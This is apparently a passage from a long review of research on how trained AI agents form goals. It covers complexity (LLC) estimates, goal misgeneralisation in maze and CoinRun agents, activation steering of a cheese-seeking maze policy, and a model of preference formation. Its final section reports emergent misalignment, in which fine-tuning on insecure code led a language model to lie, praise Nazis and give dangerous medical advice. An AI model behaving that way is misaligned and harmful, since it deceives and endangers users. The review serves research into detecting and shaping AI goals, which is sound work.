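Complexity estimates can also distinguish between trained networks with similar training loss. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different step sizes, batch sizes and momentum, and most of the networks reached a training loss near zero. Those trained with larger steps, smaller batches or more momentum had lower estimated LLCs and classified new images more accurately. The true LLCs are unknown, so these estimates are only useful for comparing the networks with each other.

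### Measuring one part of a network

A refined LLC measures the complexity of a single component by changing only that component's weights during sampling. Researchers can also calculate the loss on one kind of data, such as computer code, to see how complex the component is for that data.

George Wang, Hoogland and colleagues applied this method to the 16 attention heads of a two-layer language model. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. The heads' estimates started out similar and separated during training, and heads with the same job tended to follow similar curves. The researchers could check these groups because they already knew what some of the heads did. They also found a previously unknown circuit for recognising set phrases. Sampler quality matters here too. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests on individual heads of a four-layer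 model, RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves, but plain SGLD did not.

The study of Pythia-1B is a harder test because Ji and colleagues first identified the model's bracket circuit without using geometry. They removed each of the model's 144 components in turn, measured the damage, and traced what the important ones did. They found that 26 components formed a five-stage circuit. They then checked whether they could have picked out the same components from the geometry. In the finished model, ranking the components by estimated LLC gave roughly the same order as ranking them by the damage from removing them, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation fell to 0.16 when the brackets came from natural text, where the researchers had not identified the circuit.

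The estimate's results over training were weaker inside the circuit, where they mattered most. A version that counts tightly constrained directions followed changes in a component's importance fairly well outside the circuit, with a median correlation of 0.47, but the correlation inside it was 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained, which leaves the count unchanged. If values form in a similar way, the robot's pull towards red things could grow much stronger without changing its estimated complexity.

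### Larger models

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated LLCs for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Related methods have been applied to a model with nine billion. There are no known true values to check against at this size, so the researchers compared the estimates with how well each model withstood compression. They rounded every weight to one of a fixed number of levels and looked for the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. In theory, a more complex solution needs finer rounding because its weights can change less before the loss rises. Each model did need finer rounding as its estimated LLC rose, and the relationship was close to linear (R² of at least 0.98) over selected ranges of checkpoints.

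This shows that the estimates contain some information about large models. But both quantities rise during training, and a plot of the required rounding against training time looked much like the plot against the LLC. Anything else that grew steadily during training might have fitted equally well. Comparing models with equal training but different complexity would be a better test. Urdshals and colleagues say that the estimates are sensitive to the settings and probably differ from the true values.

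### Two agents with opposite goals and the same LLC

Even a perfect complexity estimate could not identify a network's goal. Suppose an agent can move up, down, left or right on a square grid with cheese in the top-left and bottom-right corners. An episode ends when the agent reaches either corner. The agent always starts on the diagonal from bottom-left to top-right, so the two corners are equally far away. Agent A always goes to the top-left corner.

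We make agent B by reflecting the grid in that diagonal, which swaps the two cheese corners, "up" with "right", and "left" with "down". In a fully connected network, we can produce B just by rearranging A's weights. The weights attached to each square move to its mirror-image square, and the weights attached to each action move to its mirror-image action. If w is A's weights and M is the rearrangement, B's weights are Mw. Agent B always goes to the bottom-right corner.

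Let G be the regret, the gap between the best possible expected reward and what a policy earns. Elliott and colleagues use regret in place of loss to estimate LLCs for agents in a simple grid world. Because the training environment is its own mirror image,

G(Mw) = G(w) for every w.

Rearranging weights does not change volumes. For every tolerance ε, the region of nearly-as-good parameters around B is therefore exactly as large as the region around A:

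V_B(ε) = V_A(ε), and so λ_B = λ_A.

No number of LLC estimates in the original room can distinguish A from B, even with a better sampler, because the sampler's noise and pull apply equally to all the weights, so the estimates can differ only by chance. The free energy formula cannot distinguish the agents either, since their regret and complexity are equal. But one episode with all the cheese moved to the top-left corner would distinguish them, because A will find the cheese and B will walk away from it.

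Most pairs of goals are not mirror images. Seeking litter and seeking red things, for example, probably have different coefficients, but the coefficients alone don't show which goal a robot has. If one robot's estimate is 40 and another's is 55, an engineer still has to find out which robot seeks litter.

The more general rule also doesn't always have the lower complexity estimate. It did in the regression study by Carroll and others, in which both solutions came from the same kind of network. But when Lakkapragada compared two different kinds of model on a wave-shaped curve, the one intended to memorise had a lower estimate than the one intended to generalise.

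The estimate also depends on the choice of data. If all the litter in the training room is red, any weights that affect only the robot's response to blue litter have no effect on the training loss, so they add nothing to the LLC. But those weights help determine what the robot will do in a room with blue litter, which is what engineers want to know. They could include blue litter in the data for the estimate, but only if they already suspected that colour mattered.

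### Using estimates to study goals

An LLC estimate can still help researchers who have other evidence about a network's goal.

| What an estimate can support | How it would appear | What researchers need as well |
|---|---|---|
| The network has moved to a different solution | A sudden rise or fall between checkpoints | Behavioural tests from before and after the change |
| One solution is more complex than another | A higher estimate with the same architecture, data and settings | A hypothesis about which goal each solution has |
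| A particular component has changed | A change in its refined LLC | Experiments that disable or edit the component |
| Something has changed that the loss curve hides | A moving estimate while the loss stays flat | Data on which the possible goals lead to different behaviour |

Suppose engineers save the tidying robot's weights every hour, and the complexity estimate jumps between the sixth and seventh hours while the loss barely moves. They could test both versions in a room with blue litter and a red toy. If the earlier robot bins the toy and the later one bins the litter, the engineers have found a change of goal and know roughly when it happened. Using the estimate to choose which versions to test could save a great deal of testing in a long training run. The engineers could then use refined LLCs to choose which components to examine first.

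The jump could also be unrelated to goals. The robot might have learned to steer around chairs, which would make its solution more complex without changing its goal. A goal can also change without any lasting change in the estimate. If further training turned agent A into agent B, the LLC would end at its starting value, so engineers who tested the agent only when the estimate moved could miss the change.

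## Looking inside a maze-solving network

Researchers can look for an agent's goal by moving whatever earned the reward and by changing the activity inside the agent's network. Both methods are more direct than a complexity estimate, which cannot show which goal the agent has. Researchers have used both on a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The results are shard theory's main experimental evidence, and they do not depend on any similarity between networks and brains because they come from interventions on the network itself.

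### Cheese in the corner

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. In one of them, a mouse learned to run through computer-generated mazes with cheese always in the top-right corner. When the researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse found its way through the mazes as well as before, but it ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

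Other agents made similar mistakes. In a game called CoinRun, an agent learned to run to the right-hand end of each level, where the coin had always been, and generally ignored a coin placed anywhere else. Agents did this much less often when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. Another maze agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, much as the tidying robot might go after anything red.

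The researchers also trained mice with the cheese placed at random within a larger region at the corner. The larger the region, the more often the mouse found cheese in other parts of the maze. But the corner kept attracting the mouse until the region was quite large. This surprised Langosco and colleagues, because going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward.

### Where the mouse went

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the mouse whose cheese had always been in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Turner supervised the project. The mouse's policy is a network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image patch by patch. The network has no memory, but at each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and chooses one of four moves or stays still. By the end of training, the mouse reliably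 reached the cheese.

With the cheese anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the top-right corner, and occasionally to neither. The researchers wanted to know whether features of the maze could predict which. They ran the mouse in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had cheese outside the training region and also had a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression,

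log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b₁d₁ − b₂d₂ − b₃d₃,

where p is the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese and the three distances are:

- d₁, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- d₂, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- d₃, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

All three fitted b's were positive, so greater distances made the mouse less likely to get the cheese. The regression was right in 82.4% of mazes it had not been fitted to, whereas always guessing "cheese" would be right in 71.4%. The maze therefore helps determine where the mouse goes. Removing d₁ from the regression lowered its accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the other two distances lowered it by less than one percentage point.

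The distance d₃ matters most for shard theory. An agent that simply wants cheese soon should care how many steps away it is, not how close it looks through a wall. If cheese that looks close attracts the mouse more strongly, the sight of it may be activating a learned influence, as shard theory would expect. However, d₂ and d₃ are closely correlated (0.886), so their effects are hard to separate. In some regressions on a second batch of 10,000 runs, d₃ did not improve the predictions at all. Mini and colleagues also fitted the regression to 13 mice trained with cheese regions of different sizes. The coefficients for d₁ and d₂ had the expected sign in all 13, but the coefficient for d₃ had the expected sign in only nine. It was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one.

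### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that works roughly like a map of the maze. The researchers looked through them and found eleven with high values where the cheese was. When they moved the cheese, the high values moved too.

The researchers used resampling to test whether this was a by-product with no effect on the mouse. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the values in the eleven channels with values from another maze. If the channels affect behaviour only through the cheese's location, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. In 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. So the channels mainly carry the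 cheese's location, but also some other information that affects the mouse.

A broader measure gave a weaker result. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, values from a maze with cheese at a random location changed the action probabilities by 1.26%, and values from a maze with cheese in the same place changed them by 0.88%. For eleven other channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. Turner had expected a clearer difference but noted that such an average can hide large changes at a few important squares.

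### Steering the mouse

The researchers then tried to send the mouse to places they chose. They set one number in channel 55 to 5.5, at the grid position that matched their target, and left the layer's other 32,767 numbers unchanged. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they took the probability of each correct move on the path to the target and calculated the geometric mean. For a target n steps away, this is

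P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ)^(1/n),

where π₁ is the probability of the correct first move, and so on. In 13 × 13 mazes with the cheese removed, P averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These are not success rates. If every correct move had a probability of 0.65, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a single wrong move only about 1% of the time, though it could often recover from a mistake. Asked about the largest mazes, Turner guessed that editing about eleven numbers would get the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

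Steering worked best for targets near the route from the mouse's starting point at the bottom left to the top-right corner. The mouse often ignored edits for targets far from this route, just as it often ignores real cheese there. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, which suggests that cheese also affects the mouse through parts of the network that the researchers had not found.

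They also steered the mouse by adding and subtracting whole patterns of activity. To make a "cheese vector", they ran the network at the starting square with and without cheese in the maze, and took the difference:

v = A(with cheese) − A(without cheese),

where A is the full set of 32,768 numbers. They then subtracted v at every step the mouse took in that maze. At the starting square, this exactly restores the activity of a maze without cheese, but nothing guarantees that it will work anywhere else. Across 100 mazes, it made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent instead.

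A "top-right vector" came from comparing a maze with a copy in which a path reached further into the top-right corner. Adding it made the mouse more likely to go to that corner. Each vector worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make it avoid the corner.

In at least one maze, the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, and got both effects. This is some evidence that the two influences are at least partly separable, though the response to cheese is spread over many channels.

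### What people predicted

Shortly before the first results came out in March 2023, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, published *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, which asked readers to record their predictions. Turner said the team had recorded its own during the project and would publish them later. Several readers posted predictions in the comments.

| Prediction | Probability readers gave | What happened |
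|---|---|---|
| The team will conclude that one part of the policy seeks cheese and another the corner | 60% to 85% | Broadly yes, but the mouse sometimes goes to neither |
| The mouse has several goals, each active in some contexts | 15%, 20% and 60% | Mini and colleagues conclude that it does |
| An edit can halve cheese-finding without greatly affecting how often the mouse reaches the corner | 85% to 92% | The cheese vector made turns towards cheese much less likely |
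| In most mazes, editing 0.01% of the numbers can send the mouse to a range of places | 1% to 40% | One number is often enough, but not for every target |

Most of these readers expected the team to find separate pulls towards the cheese and the corner, but they disagreed about whether to call them goals. One thought it 80% likely that the mouse had a single objective, and another thought it 99% likely that the truth was stranger than either option. One reader was 75% confident that editing less than a tenth of the network would not get the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least a third of the time. By Turner's rough estimate, this prediction held for the bottom right but failed for the top left.

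Some readers also predicted the details without appealing to shard theory. One used how convolutional networks process images to infer that the mouse would head for the top right but turn aside for nearby cheese, and that straight-line distance would matter more than the number of steps. However, this reader had talked to the team about the results and admitted to being "a bit spoiled". Another gave a 90% probability that d₁ had an effect, 73% for d₂ and 70% for d₃, and d₁ turned out to have the strongest effect.

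In a comment on *Unpacking Shard Theory as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight*, Turner had made an informal prediction based on shard theory, while acknowledging that the theory was not yet developed enough for precise ones. Turner suggested that a maze agent whose exit had always been red and somewhere on the right might go right when it could see nothing red, and towards red squares when it could. This is close to what the cheese mouse did.

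In the team's first report, a forum post titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) say that testing the effect of straight-line distance was the only behavioural experiment Turner had proposed before the project began. So the theory did suggest a specific effect in advance, but the evidence for that effect is weaker than for the other two. The theory also led the team to expect a cheese goal and a corner goal, so at first they dismissed mazes where the mouse went somewhere else as exceptions. They later called this a mistake.

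One reader suggested that people also write down what they would expect if their assumptions were false. Otherwise, they could explain away a failed prediction and keep their favorite assumptions. Turner did not ask for this in his list of questions, which makes it harder to say which results would have counted against shard theory.

### A motive or a belief

A commenter on the forum post asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. Telling the tidying robot there is litter behind the sofa would send it there without changing what it wants.

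Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a target whose location depends on where the cheese is. By that definition, changing the network's representation of the cheese's location counts as changing the mouse's motivation. Turner added that any motive must eventually reduce to mechanical steps that do not look like motives. A second reply on the team's behalf pointed out that editing different channels has different effects. Channel 42, for example, affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, so each channel may feed a slightly different cheese-seeking computation.

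The commenter accepted that motives reduce to simpler steps, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent, which could respond to the same false belief with many different plans. Turner agreed that this kind of control was impractical for very advanced systems, and was more interested in how training builds motives.

Much of the evidence fits the belief interpretation better. Subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese. A cheese vector from one maze also works in another, but only if the cheese is within about two squares of the same place, as we would expect if the vector encoded a location. Adding the vector doesn't make the mouse go further out of its way for cheese, though a stronger desire for cheese should. Grietzer suggested that the mouse can already see the cheese, so a stronger signal that it is there makes no difference.

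The top-right vector is a better candidate for a motive, and the team suspected that it raises the priority of reaching the corner. But it came from a maze with a more accessible corner, so it could also represent a belief about where the open path leads. A clearer test would be an edit that stopped the mouse from going to the cheese while later layers still represented the cheese's location correctly. If the edit also erased the location, it would only have kept the mouse from knowing where the cheese was.

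### Whether other theories predict the same behaviour

Turner argued that the mouse refutes very confident versions of the view that reinforcement learning selects for goals that maximise reward. In training, going to the corner was not enough to get the cheese, which could be in any open square of the 5 × 5 region. Turner wrote that if training selected for reward first, and the network's biases only decided between equally rewarded goals, it should have produced a mouse that always goes to the cheese.

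This does not follow, because a mouse that heads for the corner and turns aside for any nearby cheese would also earn nearly full reward in training. The tie-breaking view allows training to produce such a mouse, and doesn't specify which of the many successful policies will result. The experiment does count against the assumption that the policy must pursue one simple goal everywhere. A commenter doubted that anyone held the tie-breaking view, which would favour networks that memorise their training data.

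A mouse with two fixed goals and a preference for earlier rewards would also behave in much the same way. Suppose that cheese is worth C, the corner is worth K, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number below 1. If the cheese is n steps away and the corner is m steps away, the mouse should choose the cheese when

γⁿC > γᵐK, or equivalently n − m < log(C/K)/log(1/γ).

If C is twice K and γ is 0.9, the right-hand side is about 6.6, so the mouse will walk up to six steps further for the cheese. This explains the effect of d₂ without the mouse's values changing between contexts. If being near the corner is also worth a little at every step, cheese near the corner becomes more attractive, which explains the effect of d₁. Only the effect of d₃ needs a further explanation, such as the network detecting nearby objects more strongly, and the evidence for that effect is the weakest.

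Shard theory is therefore one of several theories that fit the mouse's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues had already suggested that agents would learn a stand-in for the goal if it was present in training and easier to learn than the goal itself. The experiments inside the network also show that some of the mouse's response to cheese depends on parts that researchers can find and alter without stopping the mouse from finding its way. They do not show how those parts formed during training, because Mini and colleagues studied a network that was already trained.

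### Later work on similar networks

Later work on the same mouse traced some of its wrong turns to the last convolutional layer. Channel 121 in that layer is highly active when the path to the cheese leads up. In mazes like those used in training, this signal is almost always right. In 1,000 other mazes where the channel was highly active at the decision square, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time, but usually missed the cheese because the path up led to the corner.

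Setting channel 121 to zero confirmed that it helps cause the problem. In 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the change raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52%. At this late stage, the network has channels for directions, and the same channel can lead the mouse to either the cheese or the corner. It does not seem to have a separate part for each. This is compatible with shard theory if the influences of cheese and the corner compete earlier in the network, but nobody has traced this competition through all the layers. As *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* noted in 2024, there is still no settled definition of a shard in terms of a network's mechanisms.

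Researchers trained a smaller network on Heist, a maze game in which the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order to open locks and reach a gem. The first layer had some detectors for particular objects, but the later layers used the same channels for every target, at different levels of activity. The researchers had expected to find channels devoted to particular targets, like the mouse's cheese channels.

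In a test maze with no locks, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. When the researchers added 4.8 to every number in one layer, the agent went to the green key first 94% of the time. When they subtracted 5.8 instead, it went to the red key first, but only 52% of the time. The agent still found its way through the maze, although some of these changes pushed the network's activity outside its normal range.

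The explanation seems to be what the researchers call spatial gating. Activity is strongly negative in the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and rises towards zero as the agent collects each object. When the researchers set the activity in three arms of a maze to zero, the agent went to the fourth every time. However they rearranged the objects, the agent still avoided the three arms.

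The Heist agent's target depends on context, as shard theory would predict, but the agent does not appear to have a separate circuit for each target. An engineer would not find a green-key channel in the later layers to switch off.

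## Predicting an agent's preferences from its training history

To find out how preferences like the mouse's form, researchers have to train many agents in different ways and compare what they pursue. In a 2022 overview of shard theory, Udell set the goal of predicting an agent's specific learned values from its reinforcement schedule before observing them, and acknowledged that none of this work had been done yet.

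In *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (2022), LawrenceC identified two claims behind the aim of predicting an agent's preferences from its training history. The first is that values are path dependent, so an agent's early experience affects the values it ends up with. The second is that this dependence is regular enough for developers to work backwards from the values they want to the training that would produce them. LawrenceC considered the second claim controversial, because values might depend chaotically on the training history or on the network's random starting weights, and suggested using small networks to test path dependence.

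Brown and Young published a large experiment of this kind in May 2026. They borrowed an idea from research on animal conditioning, turned it into an equation, and tested the equation on neural networks.

### Training and testing the agents

Brown and Young's agents moved around 8 × 8 mazes and earned reward for reaching a goal object. Each object had a colour (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring). Some agents trained on one goal object throughout, while others trained on one and then another. In some runs the maze also held a distractor, a second object that was not the goal. Every agent was a convolutional network with 4.8 million parameters, randomly initialized and trained with PPO, a common policy gradient method.

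The first analysis covered 108 agents, and the full dataset covers 298. After training, each agent faced 276 test environments, one for each possible pair of 24 objects. The tests added the colour green and two shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond, so most of the choices were new to the agent. An agent trained only on red crosses might have to choose between a red ring and a blue cross, and its choice would show whether it had learned to pursue red things or crosses.

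### Coherent preferences

An agent could have a separate habit for every pair of objects, with no overall order of preference. To check, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. If R_A and R_B are an agent's scores for objects A and B, the probability that it goes to A rather than B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

A lead of 400 points means the agent picks A about 91% of the time. Brown and Young also scored the option of reaching neither object, and set that score to zero. They calculated each agent's scores from three-quarters of its pairs, and those scores correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. So 24 numbers summarise most of what an agent does in 276 environments, and its preferences are fairly coherent.

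An agent's preferences can be coherent without being the ones its trainers intended. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Brown and Young call a feature more salient if it has more influence on the agent's later choices. On average, shape was more salient than colour, and the cross was the most salient shape. Black was the least salient colour, probably because the maze walls were also black.

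### Early values persist and inhibit new ones

An agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds at the end. Across all the two-stage runs, features that appeared only in the first goal also scored much higher on average than they did in comparable agents that had never trained on them. This makes sense, because training in mazes without blue diamonds gives an agent no reason to stop liking them.

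When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new feature in the second stage. An agent trained on a red object of another shape and then on red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Its preference for red grew stronger instead. Reversing the order of two goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably if the goals shared a feature, but otherwise had little effect.

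The training curves suggest why. Performance often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. In some runs it didn't drop at all, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. An agent that goes to anything red will reach red crosses without having to notice that they are crosses.

### The Rescorla-Wagner model

Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". In a 1969 experiment, Leon Kamin gave rats a shock after one signal until they had learned to expect the shock. He then presented that signal together with a new one, followed by the same shock. The rats learned very little about the new signal, although a shock had followed it every time.

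Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking in 1972 with an equation that Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, still considered the most influential in the field:

ΔV_A = αβ(λ − V_total).

Here V_A is the strength of the association between signal A and the outcome, and ΔV_A is how much it changes on one trial. The salience of the signal determines α, and the outcome determines β. The ceiling λ depends on the size of the outcome (it is unrelated to the learning coefficient, which has the same symbol). V_total is the sum of the strengths of all the signals present. Earlier theories compared the ceiling with each signal's own strength. Rescorla and Wagner used the total instead, which made learning depend on how surprising the outcome is. If the old signal already predicts the shock, V_total is close to λ and the new signal gains almost nothing.

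The equation also predicts that reward can weaken an association. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes an experiment in which Rescorla rewarded animals after each of two signals separately, and then after both together. The two signals together predicted more reward than arrived, so the animals' responses to each signal weakened.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, replaces the 4.8 million parameters of an agent with ten hidden, or latent, numbers, one for each colour and shape. It then simulates how training would change these numbers. If z is the list of ten numbers, the value of an object g is

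v(g) = φ(g) · Sz,

where φ(g) has a 1 for each of the object's two features and a 0 for the others. S is a table of saliences, which determines how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. The probability that the agent pursues a lone goal is p = e^v/(1 + e^v). At each stage of training, the simulation adjusts z in small steps to increase

J = p + τh(p).

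The first term rewards reaching the goal, and the second adds a bonus for randomness, where h(p) is the entropy of the choice and τ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus keeps the goal's value from growing without limit, so the value settles at 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted τ of 0.698 gives a final value of about 1.43 and about an 81% chance of pursuing the goal.

If every feature is equally salient and features don't affect one another, each step changes the value of each of the goal's features in proportion to

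τp(1 − p)(1/τ − v).

This is close to the Rescorla-Wagner equation, with 1/τ as the maximum associative strength and v as the total. The extra factor p(1 − p) changes how fast the agent learns but not the value at which learning stops.

### The projection rule by hand

Brown and Young show that, without a distractor, training to the end of a stage amounts to a projection. With equal salience, the rule makes the smallest change that brings the goal to its target value. Since each object has two features, each feature receives half of the shortfall.

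Suppose the target value is 2 and every feature starts at zero. A red cross starts 2 below the target, so training on it raises red and cross to 1 each. If the agent then trains on a red diamond, that object already has a value of 1 because it is red. The remaining gap is 1, so red and diamond each gain 0.5.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
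| Red diamond | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The cross keeps its value through the diamond stage, while the diamond gains only half of what it would have gained alone. This matches the persistence and inhibition that Brown and Young observed. The diamond still gains something because red was worth only half the target. If red alone had been worth 2, the diamond would have gained nothing, as in Kamin's experiment.

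The rule also predicts choices. If we offer the two-stage agent a blue cross and a blue diamond, the probabilities of going to the cross, the diamond or neither are proportional to e^1, e^0.5 and 1. The agent should go to the cross about 51% of the time and the diamond about 31%, although its most recent training was on diamonds. An agent trained only on red diamonds should prefer the diamond, going to it about 58% of the time and to the cross about 21%.

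A third stage should produce something like Rescorla's result. After training on the red cross and then the red diamond, the red cross is worth 2.5, which is above the target. More training on red crosses should *lower* the value of red to 1.25 and the value of cross to 0.75. Brown and Young did not test this, because none of their agents trained for more than two stages.

The fitted saliences explain why agents learned different things from crosses and diamonds. With the target still at 2 and values starting from zero, the fitted table splits the value of a red cross into about 1.35 for cross and 0.65 for red, and the value of a red diamond into about 0.88 for diamond and 1.12 for red. Psychologists call this overshadowing, in which the more noticeable of two signals gains most of the strength.

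If a worthless red diamond is present as a distractor while the agent trains on red crosses, going to red things no longer reliably earns reward. In the equations, cross then gains more value than red, and diamond loses value. By the same reasoning, engineers could weaken the tidying robot's preference for red by leaving red toys on the floor and not rewarding it for binning them.

### Predicting unfamiliar kinds of training

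The model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young fitted them to one set of agents and then predicted other agents' choices from their training histories alone. They measured error by how far the predicted probabilities of reaching each object or neither were from the observed ones.

| Version of the model | Held-out training histories | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
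|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Gives every outcome equal probability | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The tests on two-stage agents are the most impressive. A model fitted only to agents with a single goal predicted the preferences of agents with two, which a list of past results could not do. The full model also predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties, but Brown and Young measured this on the same data they used to fit the model.

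The version that ignored order did nearly as well, with 87.1%, while the version that used only the last stage got 77.3%. So the goals an agent has trained on matter a great deal, but their order usually matters little. The worked example suggests why. If the agent trained on red crosses and red diamonds together, the rule would give about 1.33 to red and 0.67 to each shape. Red would still be worth the most, and the agent would still value both shapes. Brown and Young suggest that their equation may also not fully capture the effects of order.

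Adding up the values of separate features also limits accuracy. Any model that does this has an error of at least 0.125 on the full dataset, while a model that gives every agent its own score for each whole object can reach 0.092. Some agents apparently respond to particular combinations, such as a red cross, in ways that their responses to red and to crosses don't explain.

### Chance, salience and the limits of the model

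Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance events in training. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) showed that the seed can change which preference an agent learns. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and then offered them a green line and a yellow gem. Many chose the line, but others chose the gem. Screens make yellow from red and green, so it seems that some agents learned to find the yellow line through the green channel and then treated the green line as their target.

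Brown and Young's red, blue and green each use a single channel, so this ambiguity cannot arise. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and one of them, unlike all the others, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, though it was just as good at getting through mazes. With one agent for each training history, nobody can tell whether an odd preference comes from the history or from luck. Brown and Young reply that many of their histories are variations on one another, so the averages are more reliable than any single agent. This supports their general findings, but a developer about to release a system would need a reliable prediction for that particular agent, which the averages don't provide.

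The saliences may not apply to other networks either. In the yellow-line experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent followed colour rather than shape, whereas Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape. Brown and Young attribute their result to the biases of convolutional networks, but they tested only one architecture, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze. They would also have to measure how salient a texture or a sound was before predicting how an agent would respond to it, so they cannot yet use the equation to predict values from a description of the training alone.

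Research on animals suggests another weakness of latent policy gradients, which keep the salience table fixed throughout training. Pearce and Bouton list findings that the Rescorla-Wagner model doesn't explain, including that animals learn more slowly about a signal they have repeatedly met with no consequence. Some rival theories hold that animals learn which signals to attend to, so salience changes with experience. Even blocking is disputed in animals, and Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, defends it against a group that reported 15 failures to replicate it. That dispute doesn't affect Brown and Young's results, because they observed the inhibition directly in networks.

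### What this supports in shard theory

The experiment supports shard theory's ideas that an agent's values depend on its whole training history and that reinforcement acts on features of the situation, such as redness, which then influence choices in new situations. The evidence for both ideas comes from networks, so it does not depend on the analogy with brains, which only suggested an equation to test. The finding that a preference for red slows the learning of a preference for diamonds also does not require the claim that genes cannot encode values or any theorem from singular learning theory.

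Some of the results fit shard theory less well. LawrenceC describes values in shard theory as *very* path dependent, but the order of training made little difference to most predictions. Shard theorists also sometimes claim that different architectures, given the same data in the same order, would form similar values. Brown and Young tested only one architecture, but if convolution explains their agents' preference for shape, that would be evidence against this claim. And if reward simply strengthened whatever computations preceded it, as in Pope and Turner's juice story, an agent should learn about diamonds whether or not it already liked red. The inhibition suggests that the size of the update also depends on how well the agent already performs, as it does in Rescorla and Wagner's equation, which predates shard theory by fifty years.

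The theory's more distinctive claims remain untested. Each score averages over many mazes, so it cannot show whether a preference is stronger in some contexts than in others. An agent with one fixed ranking of objects could produce the same scores as a collection of shards. Brown and Young did not look for separate circuits inside the networks. The mazes also gave the agents no way to get reward except by reaching the goal, so the results cannot show whether an agent would pursue reward for its own sake.

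Brown and Young hope to eventually explain how several stages of training shape the values of frontier models. A language model has no short list of colours and shapes, so researchers would first have to find out which features its training acts on.

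## Evidence from language models themselves

Recent experiments suggest that personas are one kind of feature that a language model's training acts on. Personas are the many kinds of character a model learns to imitate during pretraining in order to predict text by many kinds of author. Later training seems to change which persona the model adopts as an assistant, and so how it behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on. Most of these experiments were not designed to test shard theory or singular learning theory (SLT), so it isn't obvious whether either theory predicted the results.

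### Broad effects of narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported what they called emergent misalignment, in work that *Nature* published in January 2026. They fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code and no warning. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, recount that the model went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) stresses a control from the original study, in which the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

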